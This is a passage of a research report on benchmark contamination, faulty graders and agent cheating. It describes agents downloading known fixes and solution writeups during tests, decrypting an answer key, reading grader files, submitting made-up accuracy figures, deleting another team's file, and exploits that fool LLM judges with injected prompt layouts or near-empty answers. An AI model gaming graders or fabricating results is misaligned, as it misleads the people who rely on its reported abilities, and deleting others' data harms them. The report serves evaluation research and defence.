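Language models have no comparable split. They train on a large part of the public web, where public benchmarks are also found. Developers can search their own training data for test questions, and *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) traces the standard method to the GPT-3 models. This method splits the training and test text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word fragments, and removes training text that shares n-grams with the test.

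*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes such a search for a family of open models. The developers looked for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks, gave rare ones more weight, and removed documents that matched the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched.

That figure is a share of documents, not of test questions, so it can be small even if the dataset contains the whole test. In a dataset of 10 million documents, 0.026% would be 2,600 documents, enough to contain every question in a 500-question benchmark several times over.

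The search also misses rewording. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, begins "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week". A web page might phrase this as "Twice a week, James sends each of two friends a letter of three pages". The arithmetic is the same, but the sentences share no run of eight words. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for reworded duplicates of programming problems in the training data of the open model Olmo. They were rare in the data as a whole, yet most test questions had at least one, and the standard filters removed few of them.

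Benchmark designers can make filtering easier with a canary string, a long random code that they put in every benchmark file. A developer can then delete any document that contains the code. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has probably trained on one of the files. But people who copy a question into a forum post seldom copy the code, and designers who build a benchmark from existing web pages can't add the code to the originals.

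### Testing a model from outside

Outsiders usually can't search the training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to text. The questions in most test sets come in no meaningful order, so a model that has never seen the test set should assign the published order about the same probability as any other order, while a model that trained on it may have memorised the published order.

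In the simplest version, the tester computes the probability of the whole file in its published order and in m random orders. If k of the random orders are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 random orders is as probable as the original, p is 0.01. With m shuffles, this version of the test can't give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence requires an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues instead cut the file into pieces, compare the published order of each piece with the average of its shuffled versions, and test whether the published order scores higher on average.

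To see whether this works, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data to which they had added ten test sets, some once and others up to 100 times. The test reliably detected the sets that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes detected a set that appeared only twice. They found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public language models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to several models with about seven billion parameters and found contamination in all but one. These results don't contradict each other, since the two studies used different models and benchmarks.

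A positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on the file, but it doesn't measure how much the model's score rose. A negative result is weaker evidence that it is clean, because the model may have seen the questions scattered over many web pages, with no order to memorise. Other methods check whether the model is unusually confident on test questions. However, when Wang, Li and colleagues tried ten detection methods on deliberately contaminated models, a short period of reinforcement learning weakened the signals, even though much of the inflation in the scores remained (*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, 2025).

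### Writing the test again

A more direct approach is to write new questions like the old ones and see whether the score drops. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model.

Suppose a model gets 85% of 1,000 old questions right and 80% of 1,000 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

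√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points, so the gap of 5 points is about 2.9 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both kinds of question, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 300 comparisons. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the new questions may simply be harder.

A model older than the first set of questions can help settle this, because it can't have trained on them. If it scores 60% on the old questions and 56% on the new ones, the new questions' extra difficulty probably explains about 4 of the 5 points. Chance could easily account for the remaining point.

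Zhang and colleagues made several checks of this kind. They matched the two sets on the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models that predate GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets. If anything, the new problems seem slightly easier.

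Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, as one would expect if they had memorised part of it. The leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models had learned to do the arithmetic whether or not they had seen the questions. Even Phi-2, a small model that scored 6% lower, solved more than half of the new problems, so it could do much of the arithmetic even though contamination had inflated its GSM8K score.

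Newer tests show larger effects. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions that take a long web search to answer. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts without a search tool. The researchers then had people write 335 questions that each depend on a little-known fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, the agents scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about as much effort for both sets, so extra difficulty probably isn't the main reason for the drop.

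The models could do this without having trained on BrowseComp's questions, because a model that knows a great deal can guess an answer and search only to confirm it. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. The models then scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% without a search tool. They apparently gave up correct guesses when they couldn't confirm them.

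*MemoReason* (2026) also found an effect of familiarity beyond remembering answers. It pairs questions about real documents with questions of the same structure about fictitious ones. Accuracy was up to 15.7% lower on the fictitious questions, and when models got those wrong, they seldom gave the answer from the real document. A gap between old and new questions can therefore mean that a model reasons better about familiar material, even if it has never seen the test.

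### The case against SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of old software bugs, has 500 tasks from 12 public projects. OpenAI published it in 2024 after engineers screened a larger set for faulty tasks, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

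The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed from the original in some detail. For example, the tests for one task import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution fails if it has no function with that name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things not mentioned in the description. One description covers a single bug, but the tests also check for two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

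The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. Still, 82 tasks are 16% of the 500. If a system could pass none of them without inside knowledge, it could honestly score at most about 84%.

Unfair tests can also expose memorisation, since a system may pass them by reproducing the original fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web software Django, requires a parameter named "edit_only" that the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

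OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the correct fix and 15 turns to find a prompt that made the other model reproduce what it had memorized. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when GPT-5 gave it only a task's identification number. GPT-5 could have leaked the answer in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The published examples show that each model had seen some of the tasks, but not how many.

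*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the number for a different group of models. Experts revealed each task description piece by piece, without any code, and compared the model's replies with the hidden solution. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and produced details of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The larger figure includes tasks where the model only named the right files or functions. It might sometimes work these out from general knowledge of the software, but details of the fix or the tests are harder to produce without memory of the task.

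To find out how much this familiarity helps, they disguised the software. They reworded the description, renamed files and functions (turning "QuerySet" into "LedgerSuite", for example), reordered functions, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. They then ran the tests to confirm that the bug remained and everything else still worked. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming caused the largest drop of any single change.

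The scores on SWE-bench Verified might have dropped because the disguise made the software harder to understand. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on tasks created after the models' release. The agents needed more steps with the disguise but solved as many tasks as without it. Memory is therefore a better explanation for the drop, although it could include general memory of a famous project as well as memory of the particular bug.

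Recall also affects tests in which agents write whole programs. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents build software from a specification based on a public project, and measures what share of the 12-grams in their code also occurs in the original. For Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the share was above 50% on 24 to 30 tasks each, and Fable 5 reached 98% on one task. Programs that do the same job will have some code in common, but eight other models never exceeded 50%, so the specification alone can't explain this much overlap.

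Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its own probing had found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model that reproduced a complete fix word for word. That probing tested what models remember, but agents can also look for the fix while they work on SWE-bench Pro.

### Finding the answer during the test

A benchmark can leak its answers even if it is too new for any model to have trained on it. Suppose a model's training data ends in January, a programmer fixes a bug in March, and a tester gives the bug to the model in June. The fix can't have caused training contamination, because it wasn't public when the developers collected the data. But an agent with internet access can download the fix during the test. This is solution contamination, and it depends on what the agent can reach at that time.

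The CAISI investigation that caught o3 downloading newer software also covered Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag. The challenges come from past competitions, and many competitors had published their solutions. GPT-5 downloaded one of these solutions, searched it for the characters that flags begin with, and submitted what it found. CAISI recorded GPT-5 succeeding this way three times and o3 once. Agents found another task's flag without the internet because its configuration file accidentally included it.

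These successes were rare. Hamin and Edelman found them in 0.3% of the Cybench logs, and found successful lookups of newer code in 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. Both figures are lower bounds, because a language model searched the logs and people then confirmed its findings, so any cases it missed are left out.

A more recent study found far more of this in a stronger model. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor examined 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. A second model was given each task and trajectory, but not whether the run had passed, and classified whether the agent had retrieved a known fix. It flagged 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of the trajectories, the agent found the corrected code on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's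 version history, which the benchmark's files included.

Cursor then reran the test with the version history removed and the internet mostly blocked. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were retrieved, they account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. It could apparently pass about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, though it may have remembered some of the fixes from training. Its 73.0% score without internet access is the better guide to what it can do. Even that may be slightly too low, since blocking the internet also removes documentation that a programmer would normally consult.

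Cursor did the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. These are some of the results, each at the highest effort setting listed for the model:

| Model | Open environment | Restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
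| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.6 went from last place to third, and Composer 2.5 went from third to last. Among the Claude models, each newer version lost more than the one before, while the GPT models lost less than Opus 4.8 did. Telling agents to keep working without stopping also led to more attempts to retrieve the fix.

Sometimes the test environment leads an agent to search for the answer. In one task, an agent had to repair an old bug in a program called jq. It tried to reproduce the bug, but the copy of jq on the test machine already included the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and searched for the solution.

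A leak of this kind can also mislead a developer about how well its own training is going. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that a model in training at the AI company Poolside improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, reaching about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the public ranking, above much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped in the same way, and found that the task files still contained the projects' version history.

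Agents that answer questions by searching the web can come across the answer key without looking for it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), using six medical benchmarks whose questions often appear on exam-preparation sites. On MedMCQA, one of the older ones, the agent Tongyi Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions, and got about 95% of those right. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, visited such pages for 60 of 100 questions from another benchmark, MedQA.

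The study estimates that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, but this figure is uncertain. It comes from only 149 questions, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% where its search results included no pages related to the benchmark. The second group has 77 questions, so the standard error of its score is more than 4 points. The groups may also differ in difficulty. On MedQA, the agent did worse on questions where it came across benchmark pages (88.0%) than on the rest (92.8%), perhaps because it searches longer on hard questions and so finds more of these pages. Asking the same questions with those pages blocked would give a more reliable estimate.

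OpenAI advises benchmark designers to protect published answers with a password, but this may not stop a capable agent. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 detected that it was being tested, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key. Encryption keeps readable answers out of search results and training data, but an agent that can run code and obtain the key can still decrypt them.

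The scaffold can also leak information that the agent didn't search for. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, one scaffold put test code within the agent's reach in 415 of 429 traces. The agent may not have used the code in all of them, but an agent that reads the tests knows exactly what the grader will check and can write something that passes those checks and does nothing else.

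## How do graders pass work that solves nothing?

A grader examines what a system leaves behind, such as a short answer, a program or a changed database. The grader's designers have to assume that only a system that did the intended task would leave that evidence. When they are wrong, work that solves nothing can pass, even if the system has never seen the answers or the tests.

### What each kind of grader assumes

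The simplest grading method is exact match, which passes an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer. This works when the answer is hard to guess, like a ten-character confirmation code, but a system can guess "yes" or "2" without doing the task. Exact match also rejects correct answers that are worded differently, such as "The answer is 2" when the reference is "2".

Substring matching solves the second problem by passing any response that contains the reference answer, but it assumes that the agent commits to one answer. If the reference is "Paris", then "It is not Paris" passes, and so does a list of every capital in Europe. Graders that compare numbers can also pass wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes a grader that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger.

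Code can pass its unit tests and still fail on inputs the tests don't cover. For example, if a function should return its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, but every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a similar fault in KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but not the input's shape or layout in memory, and they overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, an automated attacker tried a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks and, for 28.5% of them, found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests.

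Formal proof has a similar limit. The proof checker Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five formal-proof benchmarks, also in the survey, found some statements that were empty and others that nobody could prove.

Other graders check the final state of a website, computer or database, such as whether a flight reservation exists. This is reliable only if nothing but the intended work can produce that state. For example, CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. In one type of attack, the agent inserts a command that makes the database pause if some condition is true, then uses the delay to tell whether the condition is true. The grader checked only whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass even if the command never ran. Zhu and colleagues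 found that this overstated performance by 32.5%.

When correct answers can take many forms, a language model often acts as judge. It receives the question, the response and usually a reference answer or a list of criteria, and returns a verdict. This works only if the model assesses the content of the response and ignores any instructions hidden in it. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a failure on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. An agent had to find a route's travel time and answered "45 + 8 minutes". The grader accepted this, although the sum is 53 and the correct answer was 63.

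### The agent that did nothing

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main criteria. The first, task validity, requires that a system can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark targets. The second, outcome validity, requires that the grader pass a piece of work if and only if the system completed the task. A score measures the ability only when the benchmark meets both criteria.

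A clear example is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), in which the agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent would refuse, so the grader checks that the database is unchanged. An agent that returns only empty responses changes nothing and passes all of these tasks. It scored 38% on the airline tasks overall, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

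The GPT-4o agent may still have been useful, helping many customers with permitted requests while wrongly changing tickets for others. The do-nothing agent helped nobody. Reporting scores separately for permitted and forbidden requests would show this difference. The grader checked the database correctly every time, but a correct database doesn't show that the agent looked up the ticket and applied the rule, which is the ability the forbidden requests are meant to test.

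An agent can pass a few more τ-bench tasks by sending the customer the entire database, because the grader checks whether the reply contains certain text. Zhu and colleagues count the do-nothing result as a failure of task validity, but the checks that τ-bench fails are on their list for outcome validity, so the two criteria are not sharply separated.

A detailed assessment of ten benchmarks found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent could not read the tests without the password, but it could replace them and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

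Papers on some newer benchmarks report how well the benchmarks meet the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) presents one such benchmark, in which a separate agent computes each score with the standard grading code and another checks each trajectory for attempts to game the evaluation.

### Ten benchmarks and 219 flaws

Reviewing a benchmark by hand is slow, and new ones appear every month. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an automated auditor built at UC Berkeley around a coding agent. BenchJack first maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, especially where the tested model's output enters the grader. It then searches the code for known types of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it to see how high it can score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and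 use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

The team applied BenchJack to ten popular agent benchmarks. It reported 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a task. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, where the exploit passed all the database tasks but not the rest. Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes:

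| Flaw | Failed assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent cannot change the environment in which the grader runs | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same environment as the agent's patch. It restores the original test files but keeps new files, including a settings file that can change every result to a pass |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent cannot reach the answers | NetArena's public code includes all 5,000 questions and answers for one of its applications |
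| Agent's code runs in the grader | A submitted answer is only data | AgentBench's database grader runs some answers as code, so one answer can disable the check for all later tasks |
| Instructions to the judge | The judge will assess the response and not obey it | WebArena pastes the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends |
| Weak string matching | A response that contains the right string answers the question | One long list of numbers and common words passes many WebArena tasks |
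| Gaps in the scoring logic | Anything that has not failed has succeeded | MLE-bench records no score if its scoring formula crashes, and later steps do not treat a missing score as a failure |
| Trust in output the agent can alter | The result comes from the grader | FrontierSWE reads the final reward from a file that the agent could have written beforehand |
| Excessive permissions | Unnecessary access does no harm | AgentBench gives a program administrator rights and control over the host machine's containers, although the task needs neither |

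BenchJack's ten working exploits confirm the flaws they use, but many of the other flaws among the 219 may not be exploitable on their own. The total is also a poor guide to severity, because most flaws affect either a single task or an entire benchmark, so one design mistake can matter more than dozens of small ones. In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was poor isolation, trust in output the agent can alter, or both. An agent can exploit either without knowing anything about the individual tasks.

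Such flaws are also the hardest to repair. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch each benchmark, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. But BenchJack found new exploits in the patched versions, and the share of tasks it could pass fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. If the agent and the grader run in the same process, patching one exploit leaves others available, so the builders have to separate the two.

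Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, which had sounder designs. It reached zero on WebArena and on OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers. BenchJack found no further exploits in those two, but a more capable attacker still might.

The same team had already published a blog post in April 2026 about an audit of eight benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's exploit agent scored 100% on five of them and about 100% on a sixth. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld. The BenchJack paper's results are separate: it does not cover GAIA and reports a near-perfect score on OSWorld.

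### Possible cheating and actual cheating

An exploit built by auditors does not show that any model on a public ranking cheated. BenchJack had the benchmark's source code and instructions to find a way around it. A model under test is normally given a task and may have no information about the grader. It may also be unable to find the exploit, or may do the task instead of using it.

In the earlier formula, h is the share of unsolved tasks that a system passes by shortcuts. An audit shows which tasks can be passed this way, so it gives an upper limit for h. If auditors can pass every task without solving it, h could be anything from 0 to 1, and a system that scores 70% may have solved none of the tasks.

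Only trajectories can narrow this range. For example, the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to Wang and colleagues, it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the version history. That is serious, but far from the 100% an exploit could have achieved, and the model exploited a different flaw from the settings file that BenchJack used.

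Audits let builders close a loophole before a model finds it during a test or in training.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Language-model judges can pass worthless answers even when the agent has no access to the grader's files. Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested this in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) with "null models", programs that give the same response to every instruction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 judge compares each response with one from a reference model. Responses that only praised themselves, however, won less than 1% of the comparisons.

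A response that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt did much better. It contained a fake instruction to output nothing, followed by two fake blank answers, so the judge apparently compared the blanks. After the benchmark's adjustment for length, this response won 76.8% of the time. Adding a string of characters found by random search raised that to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. The string also worked on instructions not used in the search.

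Much simpler responses can fool a grader too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped answering questions and was producing only phrases like "Solution", which its judge kept rewarding. They then tested ten near-empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:", on five sets of mathematical and general questions. They gave the judges the question, the correct answer and the response, and asked whether the response was correct. Since none of the ten responses answered a question, every acceptance was a mistake.

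| Judge | Accepted on average | Accepted in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A judge's worst case is the combination of response and question set on which it made the most mistakes. Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the competition mathematics problems in the MATH question set. These judges are all more than a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

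A larger judge is not necessarily safer, as the two Qwen models show. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes the problem to larger models more often solving the question themselves instead of assessing the response. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on MATH fell from 78.7% to 2.8%. On one set of general questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judges also often need to see the question to assess a general answer.

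Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Retraining the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 responses, cut each to its first sentence, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. This judge accepted only 0.1% of the near-empty responses on average, although the added data included none of the ten. It agreed with human graders as often as GPT-4o did.

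That test used a fixed list of responses, but a model in training can keep finding new ones. In a reinforcement learning experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers. Training the judge further on phrases known to fool it prevented these collapses, and the average number of wrong acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42. However, a new search still found phrases that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

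Another approach is to rewrite the judge's criteria. In *PReMISE* (2026), a language model studies responses that the judge wrongly accepted and proposes edits, such as a clause about what not to reward, a cap on the score, or wording that refers to something observable. The method keeps an edit only if it reduces wrong acceptances without making the judge much less reliable.

Many tasks do not need a language-model judge. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, mainly uses ordinary code that converts answers to a standard form before comparing them. The code's verdicts matched those of a language-model judge 99.87% of the time, and the benchmark needs the judge for only two subjective goals.

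### Graders that reject correct work

Fixed rules are harder to fool than a language model, but they still reject some correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Rules can reject a correct answer because it is written in a different form, such as "0.5" where the reference is "1/2". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as the models under test get stronger, and suggests combining rules with a model where no good rules exist.

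Unit tests can also be too strict. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the release of SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI's later audit found more such tests among the tasks that passed this screening, and 26 of the 500 tasks had tests that accepted wrong patches. Having a coding agent write the tests does not solve the problem. In the paper's experiments, automatically written graders erred mainly by rejecting correct work.

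*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often benchmarks wrongly record a failure. The study examined 150 failed runs from five benchmarks. Two language models labeled every run, and two groups of people checked the disputed runs and a sample of the others. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected its work. Another 4.7% failed because the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task concerned the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

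The error rate depended on the type of grader. WebArena matches answers against expected text, and 5 of the 23 attempts it marked as failures were correct. WorkArena checks specific records and fields in business software, and none of its 24 failures were mistakes by the grader. These samples are small, but other studies also found many errors in WebArena. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports that about 134 of the 229 WebArena tasks that three agents all failed had a mistake in the task or its grading.

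Websites also change after a benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome browser tasks no longer worked, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

Correcting these errors requires care, because an agent may say it has finished a task when it has not. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers change a failure to a success only if they can show the agent met the requirements. They prefer records of the website's state to screenshots and the agent's final answer, and never let the agent's notes override what they can observe.

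Reviewing only failures can still bias the result, because every correction raises the score. Suppose an agent scores 40% and reviewers find that 10.7% of its failures were correct work. Its score rises to about 46%, which still includes any unearned passes among the original 40%. Dong and colleagues also examined only failures, so their study does not measure how common unearned passes are.

A strict grader also makes shortcuts relatively more valuable. Let r be the share of correct solutions that it rejects. The formula becomes

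score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)h

If a grader rejects a quarter of correct solutions (r = 0.25), a system that takes no shortcuts and solves 60% of the tasks scores 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. A system that solves only 40% but passes a quarter of the rest by shortcuts scores 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.25, which is also 0.45. If the grader had accepted all correct work, the first system would have led by five points, 0.60 to 0.55.

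Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Suppose honest attempts are correct 40% of the time and an exploit passes 90% of the time. If the grader accepts every correct attempt, the pass rates differ by 50 percentage points, and training pushes the model towards the exploit in proportion to that difference. If the grader rejects a quarter of the correct attempts, honest work passes only 30% of the time, the difference grows to 60 points, and the push is a fifth stronger. Consistent with this, Gupta and Joshi report that when models can alter their own grader, hacking succeeds most readily where legitimate reward is scarce. A model can also adapt to a wrong rejection, as one did by learning to answer in Chinese when a checker rejected answers in English.

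The harm that grading errors do in training depends on how often they occur, but also on whether the model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment in the survey, a model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Those errors were random, so the model could not learn to produce them. In another experiment, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", which a model can learn to write, and accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

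## How often do current agents cheat, and what counts as cheating?

Measured cheating rates range from under 1% of runs to more than 60%, and the same model's rate can vary widely between tests. Rogero reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. On a set of hacking challenges, the same model tried to cheat on 30% of the tasks, but on only 4% when the prompt included a threat of automatic failure. Readers need to know the tasks, the definition of cheating and the instructions to interpret such a rate.

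### Three measurements

CAISI found successful cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found far more on challenges from the same set. The researchers, from the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty challenges, a command line and web search. They ran every model under three prompts and audited all 1,518 trajectories using a language model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers. They counted an agent as cheating if it searched for a challenge's published solution or looked for the flag in its own test environment. Searching for a general hacking technique did not count.

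When the prompt did not mention cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated on at least one task. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, passed no tasks. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without any sign of cheating.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models and found much lower rates. The agents had no internet access and did four kinds of work: processing data, analysing logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. Every task could be solved honestly, and the prompt didn't mention cheating or evaluation. A program searched each run's log for six kinds of exploit, such as reading the grader's files, altering the code that measures the result, or making up the output of a skipped step.

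In one run, o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. It found a folder with the grader's list of answers and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, inferred that the program never loaded the trained model, and submitted made-up accuracy figures with an empty model file.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. Its later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning. The gap appeared in all four kinds of work and fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens exploits. As Thaman acknowledges, this isn't proof, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

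The most recent results are in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the AI security firm Gray Swan. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%, and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

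Gray Swan defines cheating broadly as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Many people would sooner call that careless or destructive than cheating.

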